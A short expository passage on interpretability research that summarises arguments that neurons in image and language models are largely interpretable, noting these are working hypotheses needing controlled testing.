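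Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hardly any last-layer neurons were easy to interpret in the image network where many of those examples were found, but with later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly describe neurons in language models as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize.

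If this is right, researchers could remove one source of error by studying a model's own neurons and relying less on substitutes such as transcoders. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis. Researchers would still need to test readable neurons with the same controls as any other feature, because random networks can also produce readable features.
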